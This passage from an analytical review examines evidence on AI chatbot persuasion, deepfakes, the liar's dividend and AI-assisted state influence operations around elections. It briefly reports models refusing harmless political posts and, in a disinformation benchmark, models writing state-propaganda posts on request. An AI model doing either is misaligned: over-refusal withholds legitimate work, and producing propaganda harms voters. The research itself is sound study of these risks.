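Surprisingly, success in changing opinions did not predict success in getting signatures. The first experiment compared 15 versions of the chatbot, made by combining five models with three kinds of instruction. The correlation between opinion change and signatures was 0.05, where 1 would mean that versions that changed more minds always won proportionately more signatures. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18.

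This result compares versions of the chatbot, so it does not mean that the people who changed their minds were the ones who refused to sign. It also can't rule out a moderate relationship, because with only eight versions a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The case that changing opinions and winning signatures are unrelated is stronger because the two effects seem to have different causes. Participants reported learning most from the versions that changed the most opinions, but those versions won no more signatures than the others. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight ways to win signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. The effect was 23.7 points for a chatbot free to mix all the strategies, including emotional appeals and concrete plans for when and how to act.

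Hackenburg and colleagues offer an explanation based on who responded. Opinions changed mainly among people who were not yet convinced, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had supported the cause from the start. Someone who already agrees with a petition has little room to change their opinion but may never have signed. An opponent may move from strong to mild disagreement and still not want to sign. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, so it needs repeating, but they checked that the pattern was not simply due to supporters already being at the top of the opinion scale.

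### Converting opponents and mobilising supporters

Campaigns have long treated persuading opponents and turning out supporters as separate tasks, and the American election experiment shows a similar division. Chatbots changed candidate preferences mostly among voters who opposed the candidate the chatbot promoted, and raised the stated likelihood of voting mostly among those who already supported that candidate.

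In a close race, a campaign can benefit from both persuading opponents and turning out its own supporters. A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, while a supporter who votes instead of staying home changes it by one. Suppose a campaign's chatbot can hold 1,000 conversations. If it talks to opponents and 2% switch, the margin improves by 40 votes. If it talks to supporters who might not vote and turnout among them rises by 5 percentage points, the margin improves by 50.

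Those percentages are close to what the American participants said they would do. Among Harris supporters who were less than certain to vote, those who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot rated their likelihood of voting 5 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot. In Canada, neither candidate's supporters showed a significant overall rise in their stated likelihood of voting, and in Poland only Trzaskowski's did. It is easier for people to say they will vote than to do it, and signing a petition at the end of a paid survey is a much smaller commitment than voting.

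For backsliding, mobilisation may matter more than persuasion. A leader who already has a majority has less need to win new supporters than to get existing ones to vote in a referendum or sign a petition for one. Experiments that measure only opinions would not detect this mobilisation. The leader's opponents can use the same method. One of the petitions in the UK experiments, from the civil liberties group Liberty, opposed facial recognition.

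### The cost of a persuaded voter

Researchers pay survey participants for their attention, but a campaign has to get voters' attention itself. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the cost of doing so in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In their two experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos made by human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. Both raised support for letting undocumented immigrants qualify for lower college fees by about 13 points immediately, with about 5 points remaining after five weeks.

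The researchers then spent about $200 on Meta advertisements to recruit people to talk to the chatbots, which led to 55 conversations. Offering $1 for taking part lowered the cost per conversation, and recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, lowered it further to $2.39. If each conversation has the same 5-point effect as in the experiment, persuading one voter takes 20 conversations and costs $48 to $74, depending on the recruitment method.

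For traditional campaigning, the researchers assumed that a video advertisement costs 5 cents per viewing. People watch advertisements less attentively at home than in an experiment, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect measured in an experiment would remain at home. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. At that rate, an effect of 5 percentage points shrinks to 0.05, so persuading one voter takes 2,000 viewings and costs $100.

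The comparison therefore assumes that the chatbot keeps 100% of its experimental effect and the advertisement 1%. If the advertisement kept 14%, the median answer, it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and it would become cheaper than the chatbot once it kept a little over 2%. It is somewhat reasonable to treat the two differently, since a person who types replies to a chatbot is at least attentive. But Chen and colleagues observed that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than survey participants did, so 100% is surely too high.

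Better models reduce advertising's cost advantage over chatbots but don't eliminate it. Chen, Kalla and Le found that models from 2025 were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, with effects of 20 points versus 13.5 on immigration and 13.6 versus 5.9 on the minimum wage. The advertisement's figure for the minimum wage comes from earlier research because a technical fault stopped the video from playing. If the chatbots' larger advantage, on the minimum wage, carried over to the cost model, the cheapest chatbot method would cost about $21 per voter, and advertising would still be cheaper if it kept more than 5% of its effect.

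The term "persuaded voter" also overstates the result, since the experiments measured support for a policy rather than how people would vote. Many people who change their mind about college fees will still vote for the same party.

Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet offer substantially more potential for mass persuasion than existing methods, but that this could change as models improved and people used them more. This conclusion depends more on scale than on price. They estimated that advertising their chatbot to 130 million Americans on Meta would produce 1.1 million real conversations and 57,000 votes. The research has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports almost the same cost estimates from the published version.

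### What a shift of a few points is worth

If a campaign's chatbot talks to 2% of the voters in an election with 10 million voters, it reaches 200,000 people. If it wins over 3 in every 100 of them, or 6,000 people, and a third of that effect lasts until polling day, the campaign gains 2,000 votes. The table shows how this result changes when one assumption is changed at a time.

| Change from the example | Voters reached | Immediate shift | Share that lasts | Votes gained |
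|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 3 points | one third | 2,000 |
| Lower reach | 0.9% | 3 points | one third | 900 |
| Higher reach | 10% | 3 points | one third | 10,000 |
| Weaker persuasion | 2% | 1 point | one third | about 670 |
| Stronger persuasion | 2% | 10 points | one third | about 6,700 |
| Conversations months earlier | 2% | 3 points | one seventh | about 860 |
| Conversations on the eve of the vote | 2% | 3 points | all | 6,000 |

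If all 2,000 votes come from the rival, the margin changes by 4,000, or 0.04% of the votes cast. A shift of that proportion would have been more than enough to reverse the result in Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by nearly 12,000 votes out of about five million, roughly six times the margin the chatbot could have overturned there. Nawrocki won the Polish runoff in 2025 by about 370,000 votes out of nearly 21 million, and no single change in the table comes close to that.

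Doubling any of the inputs doubles the result, but some can increase much more than others. Persuasion is already strong, and the best chatbots can perhaps double or triple the assumed shift, whereas reach could vary a hundredfold. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that research has focused too much on the effect per person and too little on how many people see the message.

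A chatbot that has to advertise for its audience may not reach even 2% of voters. When Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta and offered payment, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them, or 0.9%, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. In a country with 10 million voters, 2% would be 200,000 conversations, and at that response rate a campaign would have to show its advertisement to more than 22 million people to get them. Money is less of an obstacle, since the conversations themselves would cost well under $1 million at the prices the researchers paid.

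Hundreds of millions of people already use general-purpose chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics. A company that tilted its chatbot's answers, or a government that could make it do so, would not need to recruit an audience. Small shifts in opinion would then add up across many voters, although anyone comparing the answers could discover the tilt.

### Outside the paid survey

All these estimates come from volunteers, most of whom were paid. Participants in the three election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. Such people are unusually patient with a political argument. Being told that the chatbot is an AI seems to matter little, though. Chen and colleagues had their chatbot introduce itself to some participants as a human and to others as an AI, and found no difference in its effect.

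A more serious gap is that each participant in an experiment hears one chatbot argue for one side. In a campaign, the rival party replies, perhaps with its own chatbot, and can also attack the first chatbot's credibility. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%, so such a warning is only a partial defence.

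There is still little field evidence. In *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a canvassing chatbot on social media, using door-to-door canvassing as the benchmark. This is closer to how a campaign would work, but they studied prejudice against transgender people, not the choice between parties.

How much a chatbot persuades voters seems to depend a good deal on whether it has been instructed to, since experiments with chatbots designed to inform voters had different results. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some Californians a chatbot that drew on the official guide to the state's 2024 ballot measures, and gave others an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot's users answered detailed questions better and were less overconfident, but it had no clear effect on whether or how they voted. Macdonald (2026) reports that a Canadian chatbot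 that explains party positions also improved users' understanding of the issues, with little effect on their party preference or voting intention.

Neutral instructions do not guarantee correct answers. States United's 2026 audit of AI services, *AI and Elections*, found that ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in 89% of its answers about elections for governor, mainly because of Arizona's large and changing field. Such omissions can affect a vote without any attempt at persuasion, because voters can't choose a candidate they have never heard of. Planted falsehoods that a chatbot repeats can also affect a vote this way.

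None of these experiments measures effects on institutions. Researchers can randomly assign individual voters, but a country has only one electoral commission and one constitutional court. An experiment that assigned whole districts to a chatbot campaign could establish an effect on the official results, but it would not show what the winners did in office. Argyle and colleagues came closest to measuring an institutional effect, because they also measured how fairly people were willing to treat their political opponents. Persuasive messages moderated some participants' views on the issues but had weaker and inconsistent effects on that willingness. Changing voters' views on a policy evidently does not reliably change how they think opponents should be treated, and their views on that treatment are closer to what keeps an elected leader within the rules.

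## Experiments on fake media, trust and commitment to democratic rules

Unlike a chatbot, which persuades by argument, a forged recording looks like direct evidence. Researchers have often tested whether deepfakes deceive people and, somewhat less often, whether they make people doubt genuine recordings. They have hardly examined whether either effect makes voters tolerate leaders who break democratic rules, which is the step that matters most for backsliding.

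### Deepfakes and older kinds of fake

People can smear a politician with a false story without using AI, so a deepfake should be compared with the same lie in another form. Barari, Lucas and Munger made this comparison in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, using an experiment with 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020. They worked with industry partners and a professional actor to produce fake videos of Senator Elizabeth Warren in scandals that never happened. Some participants watched a fake video, others received the scandal as audio, text or a skit, and others saw an ordinary attack advertisement.

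Gaskell's *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?* reports that fake video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, fake audio 44% and fake text 42%. These rates are high, but the video was no more deceptive than a few sentences of text, despite being more expensive to make. The videos lowered people's opinion of the target, but WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* adds that other fakes and negative campaign advertisements had a similar effect.

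Later experiments disagree about whether fake video has stronger effects than text. Dan's *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged an innocent politician's reputation and reduced people's intention to vote for the politician, while text-only fakes did neither. However, videos made with traditional editing did as much harm as deepfakes. Hedrih's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (2025) describes an Irish experiment in which deepfakes made by an undergraduate reduced people's willingness to vote for the targets, but not consistently more than text did. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared an AI-generated video with written scenarios about international politics, and the video did not produce the strongest emotional responses.

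On this evidence, AI has mainly made fake media easier to produce, not more persuasive. An undergraduate can now make a fake that once required an editor or an impersonator.

### Newer video models

Many of the visible flaws in the deepfakes of 2020 have since disappeared. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) had about 118 students judge clips of people speaking in public, including fakes from seven video models released between July 2025 and March 2026. In each session, a student labelled 30 silent five-second clips as real or fake. The students spotted 52.6% of the new fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two collections that rely on older methods.

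The students called about 50% of the fake clips fake, but only 24% of the genuine ones, so they were not purely guessing. They did worst with LTX 2.3, an open-source model. When it animated the opening frame of a real video, they called 25.2% of the results fake, almost the same rate as for genuine footage. They did best with Grok Imagine, catching about three quarters of its clips.

A voter would usually have sound and some idea of where a clip came from. A Utah Valley University study (2026) tested over 600 participants in a more realistic social media setting. KUER's *Think you can spot a deepfake?* (2026) reports that only 16% could tell the real videos from the imitations, and that the fakes influenced opinions on matters such as a ballot initiative "just as much" as real videos did. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), which used clips from Sora 2 and Veo 3, found that people who overrated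 their ability to spot AI video were more willing to share what they saw.

So a forger can now match genuine footage, but this doesn't show that fake video is more persuasive than a written lie. To find out whether the added realism persuades more people, researchers would have to repeat the 2020 comparison of video, audio and text with current models.

### Fakes that viewers know to be fake

Labelling is the usual remedy for deepfakes, and the European Union's AI Act requires anyone who deploys one to disclose it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether such warnings stop a deepfake from influencing viewers. Their first two experiments used a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, seemingly filmed in secret in a bar, admits to taking a bribe. Some participants first read a warning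 that the video was a deepfake. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

In the second experiment, 86.5% of the people who saw the deepfake without a warning judged Carter guilty because of the video. The warning cut this to 47.1%, but only 10.4% of the control group reached the same verdict. A third experiment, about a vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat, gave similar results. In each experiment, roughly half of the people who had read a warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that the person was guilty.

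The groups were small (the 47.1% figure comes from a group of 34 people), and the setting may exaggerate the effect. Carter does not exist, so participants had no other information to judge by, and some may have treated the video as a scene in a story, where a confession is enough to establish guilt. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out.

Deepfakes can also damage the reputations of real politicians. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment that Michael Hameleers and colleagues ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. One deepfake made Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathise with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol. Another made Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch politician, appear to give an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Viewers found both much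 less believable than genuine videos, yet they thought worse of the politicians afterwards, especially if they had been supporters. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week.

It is unclear how well corrections repair a reputation. Fact-checks made viewers of the Pelosi and Buma videos even less likely to believe them but did not undo the harm. In Dan's experiment, however, a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the harm and sometimes removed it. The Pelosi and Buma videos were so out of character that most viewers already doubted them, which may have left little for a fact-check to add. Discrediting the speaker doesn't seem to make a warning more effective. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports that it did not in British experiments using a deepfake of a witness accusing someone of a crime.

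### Doubt about genuine recordings

The legal scholar Nate Persily considers the liar's dividend a greater harm than deception, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). An early experiment, reported in Vaccari and Chadwick's *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), found more doubt than deception. The researchers showed 2,005 people versions of a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama. The original ends by revealing the trick, but the researchers cut that part for some viewers. The shortened video did not mislead people, but it left many unsure whether it was true, and people who were unsure trusted news on social media less. The evidence that uncertainty lowered trust is weaker than the other findings because the researchers assigned the videos at random but could not assign the uncertainty. People who already distrusted the news may have been quicker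 to feel unsure.

Warnings about deepfakes can also make people doubt real videos. Clark and Lewandowsky review earlier work, including experiments by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, in which teaching people about deepfakes made them distrust all videos without helping them resist forgeries. Their own results were similar. A general reminder that deepfakes exist did not change whether participants thought Carter's genuine confession was fake, but it lowered their average rating of Carter's guilt from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from −3 to 3. When the researchers falsely labelled the genuine video a deepfake, the share of people who relied on it to find Carter guilty fell from 90% to 66%.

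Many viewers doubt real footage without being prompted. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged whether clips were real or AI-generated, and they mistook 36% of the real footage for AI-generated. They were particularly suspicious of natural scenery.

### What a false denial gains

Doubt helps a guilty politician only if voters accept the denial. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether they do in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read a transcript or watched a video of a politician making an insensitive or embarrassing statement that had caused a real scandal. The four politicians used, two from each party, were no longer in office. In most of the experiments, the politician then said nothing or falsely claimed that the story was fake. Politicians who made this claim either stressed how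 hard it is to know what is true nowadays or blamed political opponents.

Denying a written report raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when the denial appealed to uncertainty and by 0.21 when it blamed opponents. In the first experiment, 44% of the people who heard no denial said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who heard one. Even supporters of the other party became less opposed to the politician. When the report was a video, the denial did not raise support in three of four tests. The exception was a denial that blamed opponents, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022.

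Schiff and colleagues think that denials fail against video because people find it harder to believe that someone faked a video. A difference in the wording of the denials may also have contributed. Denying a written report only requires saying that somebody got the story wrong, whereas calling a video a deepfake implies that somebody made the effort to fake it.

If denials mostly failed against video because people thought video was hard to fake, that protection has probably weakened since 2022. The one denial that worked against video came late in the series, when only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in early 2021. But it also came just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been unusually strong, so the cause is uncertain.

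Another of the experiments compared the claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention fakes. The claim did better than the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but better than the plain denial by only 0.06, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Politicians denied scandals long before deepfakes, so much of the "dividend" may be a benefit that lying politicians have always had. The spread of fakes may also have made plain denials more believable, but the experiment had no earlier period to compare with.

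False denials did not erode trust in the media compared with silence, though Schiff and colleagues had expected that effect as well. Trust was already low. Between 23% and 33% of the people who heard no denial said they trusted the media.

### How many voters punish their own side

Almost everyone in a democracy claims to support it, so survey questions about that support are a poor measure of what people would give up for democracy. Svolik points out that Venezuela had some of the highest public support for democracy in Latin America throughout the 2000s, while Hugo Chávez was dismantling democracy there.

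Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, therefore inferred support for democracy from people's choices. In 2018 they showed each of 1,691 American voters 16 pairs of invented candidates for a state legislature and asked which candidate in each pair they would vote for. The candidates' party, policies, age, profession and other traits varied at random. In some pairs one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as saying that the governor should ignore court rulings by judges whom the other party had appointed. When asked about the same practices one to three weeks earlier, the vast majority of voters had correctly called them undemocratic.

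Taking an undemocratic position cut a candidate's vote share by 11.7 percentage points, from 50% to 38.3%. The loss was 3.5 points in pairings that resembled real elections, where candidates held policies typical of their parties. When the candidates came from different parties, 63.1% of respondents chose their own party's candidate if neither held an undemocratic position, and 54.8% did so if only their own party's candidate held one. That 8.3-point drop is 13.1% of the party's original voters, so about seven in eight stayed loyal.

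Executive aggrandizement was among the violations that respondents punished least. They punished extramarital affairs and unpaid taxes more severely than attacks on democratic rules.

Graham and Svolik explain the leniency with a simple model of how a voter values a candidate:

Value = −α × (distance between the voter's policy and the candidate's)² − δ × M

Here α is the weight the voter puts on policy, δ is the weight on democracy, and M is 1 for an undemocratic candidate and 0 for a democratic one. Suppose a voter is at 7 on a ten-point policy scale, with α = 1 and δ = 10. The voter's own party runs an undemocratic candidate at 6, and the rival is at 4. The squared distances are 1 and 9, which gives the voter's own party an advantage of 8. The penalty of 10 is larger, so the voter defects. If the candidates are instead at 8 and 2, the squared distances are 1 and 25. The advantage grows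 to 24, and the voter stays with the undemocratic candidate even though δ has not changed.

A real election gave similar results. The day before Montana's 2017 special election for the US House of Representatives, one of the main candidates assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post and could not react. Graham and Svolik compared the shift in postal votes with the shift in election-day votes in each precinct, and found that voters punished the candidate by crossing party lines only in politically moderate precincts.

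### From distrust to tolerance

If fake media encourages backsliding by changing what voters will accept, people who have seen it should punish undemocratic candidates less. Very few AI studies have measured anything close to this. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024) told some of 1,985 Americans how campaigns use AI to deceive voters. These participants were more worried and saw a breach of campaign norms, but they did not rate elections as significantly less fair. In another experiment with 4,451 people, Democrats and Republicans disapproved when they read that their own party had used AI deceptively, but they did not like the party any less. This looks a lot like the partisan leniency in the candidate experiment. However, participants only read short descriptions, and they rated parties rather than choosing between candidates.

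The Pelosi deepfake provides a little more evidence. Americans who saw the fake, in which Pelosi appeared to side with the Capitol rioters, thought less of her but did not view the riot more favorably. Argyle and colleagues' work on AI persuasion is also relevant because it measured how fairly people would treat their opponents. No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI fakes make people more willing to accept a candidate's refusal to concede or a government's decision to override a court.

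Surveys of trust can't stand in for measures of support for democracy. Trust is a judgement of how well the press, the parties or the election officials are doing their job, while support for democracy is a view about which rules should bind whoever governs. A citizen who distrusts politicians and broadcasters may want stronger courts and stricter regulators. Similarly, Jungherr and colleagues found that reading about deceptive AI raised support for an immediate halt to AI development from 29% to 38%. A citizen who trusts the president completely, on the other hand, may see no harm in the president ignoring a judge. Distrust becomes dangerous to democracy when it has a particular target, for instance when voters come to believe that officials rigged a count and that overturning the result would therefore be democratic.

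Distrust could also protect a leader without reducing anyone's support for democracy. Respondents in the candidate experiment took the undemocratic position as a fact, but real voters first have to believe that the leader did it. Suppose the voter at 7 on the policy scale, choosing between candidates at 6 and 4, is only 70% sure that the report is true. The expected penalty drops from 10 to 7, which is less than the party's advantage of 8, so the voter stays with the party. A false denial that created enough doubt would therefore keep this voter. But executive aggrandizement often proceeds through laws and decrees that anyone can read, and a leader can't dismiss a published statute as a deepfake. Denial is more useful against evidence of secret orders, bribes or police abuse.

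### One viewing and years of viewing

Nearly all these experiments expose people to one or two fakes and question them within minutes or days, so we can learn little from them about the effects of a decade of such material. For example, a person might see one fake a week, with each lowering their trust by 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. Their trust would never fall by more than 0.4 points if half of the accumulated loss disappeared every week, but it would fall by more than 10 points in a year if none did. An experiment with a few thousand people could not reliably distinguish the initial 0.2-point drop from zero, so researchers would report no effect in either case.

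The scattered evidence on repetition doesn't settle which case is closer to the truth. A second viewing of the Pelosi video increased the damage among Americans, but the damage largely faded within the week. Schiff and colleagues found no loss of trust in the media after one false denial and say that repeated denials need separate study. People may also adapt over the years, perhaps by relying more on outlets they know, and a ten-minute experiment is too short to detect this.

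People in the control groups have also lived through years of fakes, warnings and accusations of fakery. By late 2022, nearly everyone in the liar's dividend experiments had heard of deepfakes. Comparing the groups therefore measures only the effect of one more fake on people whose trust may already have fallen.

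## Records of AI-assisted influence operations

Experiments measure how chatbots and deepfakes affect attentive volunteers. To learn how governments and their contractors use these tools, researchers study detected influence operations. These cases are good evidence that people use AI for political deception, but they provide much less evidence about how many voters the operations reach or persuade.

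### Who catches the operations

AI companies can see what a customer asks a model to do. When investigators at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trace a set of accounts to an influence operation, they ban the accounts and sometimes publish what they found. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of this kind from all three companies and from Microsoft. OpenAI's first, in May 2024, described five operations run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. The company could see a request for a batch of comments in Polish, for example, but had to search the internet to find out where the comments appeared.

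Social media companies such as Meta and X can see which accounts posted an operation's material and who responded, but often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. University researchers and private firms work mostly from public posts. They attribute an operation to a country by matching the operation's methods, accounts and websites with those of earlier ones.

Leaked documents can reveal plans that don't appear in public posts. In 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University analysed internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. The documents describe a system that gathers data on individuals, builds fake personas and writes posts to suit each target. They also mention work on Hong Kong and Taiwan and files on 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy disputed this account of its business, and the researchers had no evidence that anyone had used the system on Americans. Such documents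 are better evidence of what a company wants to do or sell than of what it has achieved.

### What operators use AI for

Operators often use AI for research before they write anything. OpenAI found that people behind Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation, had used ChatGPT to research public activity on social media. In January 2025 Google reported that influence groups used its Gemini model for research, translation and drafting, and that Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of this use.

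Translation and writing are the most common tasks in these reports. The Russian operation Doppelganger used ChatGPT to write comments in English, French, German, Italian and Polish. This saves an operator from hiring people who can write convincingly in each language.

AI can also run fake personas. In 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that managed more than 100 of them on X and Facebook for clients. The service used Anthropic's Claude model to write material for the accounts and to decide when each should like, share or comment on a post. This comes fairly close to the coordinated AI accounts that theorists have warned about, though Anthropic found that none of the content had gone viral.

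Operators combine AI with older methods to make and spread videos. Storm-1516, a Russian operation, often films real actors and uses AI to replace their faces, according to Darren Linvill of Clemson University, quoted in NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). It spreads the videos through simple bots and influencers with large followings, some of whom it pays. AI has made the videos cheaper to produce, but the operation still depends on people to find an audience for them.

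Company bans have limited effect because a banned operator can switch to a more compliant model. Quelle and colleagues asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked outlets. The requests didn't mention disinformation or the source of the claim. A model failed if it repeated the claim at full strength or made it more harmful. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 91.0% of the time, and Mistral's Ministral 14B passed 9.3%. Some of the models that did well were also reluctant to write harmless political posts, so their scores partly reflect a general caution about politics. If an operator runs a downloadable model on its own computers, no AI company will see the requests.

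### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly was a website that posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists and constantly updated stories. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University revealed that it was part of a Russian operation. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues had already downloaded its articles, so in *Generative propaganda* (2025) they could compare the site before and after it adopted a language model.

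Until September 2023, the site copied articles from a few outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit and RT, and changed little except the name of the source. On 20 September, it began publishing reworded articles instead. One of that day's articles included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others accidentally included parts of the operators' instructions, such as to favor Republicans or to take a cynical tone about NATO. The operators also had the model score news stories for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to rewrite.

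After the site switched to using AI, its daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues chose a cautious baseline for this figure, because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch and comparing with those months alone would have made the increase look larger. In their survey experiment, people found the AI-assisted articles as persuasive as the earlier ones.

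The range of topics seems to have widened too, although one of the measures is less clear than it looks. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much of each article concerned each of 28 topics, and then calculated the article's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article on topic i, so an article on a single topic scores 0 and one that mixes many topics scores higher. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which means that individual articles became more mixed. It does not measure the breadth of the whole site, since a site that covered all 28 topics in separate articles would score 0. The change in sources is better evidence that the site's coverage broadened. After the switch, the site drew largely on Fox News and Russian state media, because the model could translate articles and add the slant that the originals lacked.

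A before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that the operators may have hired staff or received more money in the same month. Hamas also attacked Israel less than three weeks later. The researchers found that the site's increased attention to guns and crime remained after they accounted for coverage of Israel and Ukraine, but the increase could still reflect the move to Fox News as a source.

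DC Weekly's operators could publish a great deal without AI. The site posted 22,889 articles between April and November 2023, about 650 a week, and for most of that time it copied them. For comparison, *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* puts the peak output of Russia's 2016 operation at almost 1,000 items a week, from a team of 400. Copying is about as cheap as using AI, but anyone can trace copied text with a search engine. AI gave the site original wording and control over the articles' slant.

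These rewritten articles were mostly there to make the site look genuine, so that more than a dozen invented stories would pass as journalism. The best known, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media accounts, including those of members of Congress. The rewritten articles may have helped, but nobody knows how widely the story would have spread without them.

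### Rating how far an operation spreads

Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, published the six-category Breakout Scale in 2020 so that researchers could compare operations while they were still under way.

| Category | How far the material has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading beyond one community on each |
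| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat it |
| 5 | A celebrity, politician or other prominent person repeats it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

OpenAI rated all five operations in its May 2024 report Category 2 or lower. The yacht story belongs in Category 5 because members of Congress repeated it. An influence operation would belong in Category 6 if it prompted a decision like Romania's annulment of its 2024 presidential election.

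The scale is useful because investigators can apply it without access to a platform's private data. But it measures spread, so a claim can reach Category 5 without changing anyone's mind. A senator who repeats a falsehood may have believed it already, and so may the senator's followers. A message that stayed within one local Facebook group would be in Category 1 even if it persuaded 5,000 voters.

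### Who saw the 2016 campaign

The best evidence on how such exposure affects voters predates generative AI. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly during the 2016 campaign and collected the posts in their feeds. This let them see who had been exposed to Russian accounts and whether those people's views had changed.

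Eady and colleagues estimate that posts from the Russian accounts could have reached at least 32 million American users in the eight months before the election. But 1% of the people in the study, or about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposure to these posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the month before the election, participants had an average of four Russian posts a day in their feeds, compared with 106 from national news organizations and 35 from politicians. The typical participant had no Russian posts in any given week.

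The people exposed were also unlikely to be persuaded, because most already agreed. The operation favored Donald Trump, and strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on issues, their polarization or their vote.

This doesn't prove the effect was zero. The study didn't assign exposure at random, and because about 15 people received so much of the exposure, it could have missed a moderate effect of heavy exposure. It also covered only Twitter and couldn't measure the effect of years of news coverage about the operation. Still, the study is a strong reason not to infer persuasion from a large audience figure.

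Most people who saw the Russian posts saw them because an ordinary account they followed had retweeted them. By election day, such retweets made up 75% to 80% of the exposure. Using AI to write more posts would not by itself make people want to retweet them.

It is hard to tell how operations on Twitter, now X, have changed since then. Cho and Yoon (2026), in *Amplification to Synthesis*, compared posts from presidential debate nights in 2016 and 2024. The share of original posts rose from 59% to 93%, and posts on the same subject had far fewer words in common, a pattern they consider consistent with AI-written propaganda. But the 2016 posts came from known Russian accounts, while the 2024 posts were a general collection of posts about the election. Ordinary people also write original posts in their own words, so the difference is weak evidence that Russian methods changed.

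### The 2026 US midterms

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 provide the fullest recent record, most of which concerns two Russian operations. Researchers call one of them Matryoshka or Operation Overload. The name "Overload" refers to the operators' practice of asking newsrooms to check the operation's own forgeries, which wastes journalists' time and may tempt them to publicise the material.

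In early September the Bot Blocker project, which tracks pro-Russian bots, warned that this network was spreading AI-generated videos in which celebrities such as Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher urged people not to vote for Democrats. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that the network posted clips on X under the logos of real news outlets.

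Bloomberg found that the network had used fake engagement to make some of the clips look popular. A clip could gain as many as 200,000 views in its first hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts. Bots may have accounted for most of the views. On this evidence, the celebrity videos would rate no higher than Category 1 on X.

The other operation, Storm-1516, had more success. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account with few followers posted two videos on X that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual misconduct. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, judged that AI had probably been used to make them. NPR's account shows how the operation found an audience:

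1. A network of 15 accounts that Linvill identified as bots shared the post immediately.
2. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos. Researchers had seen them promote Storm-1516's claims before, and one of them had advertised for paid partnerships.
3. Other accounts then posted the influencers' versions in replies to politicians and journalists.
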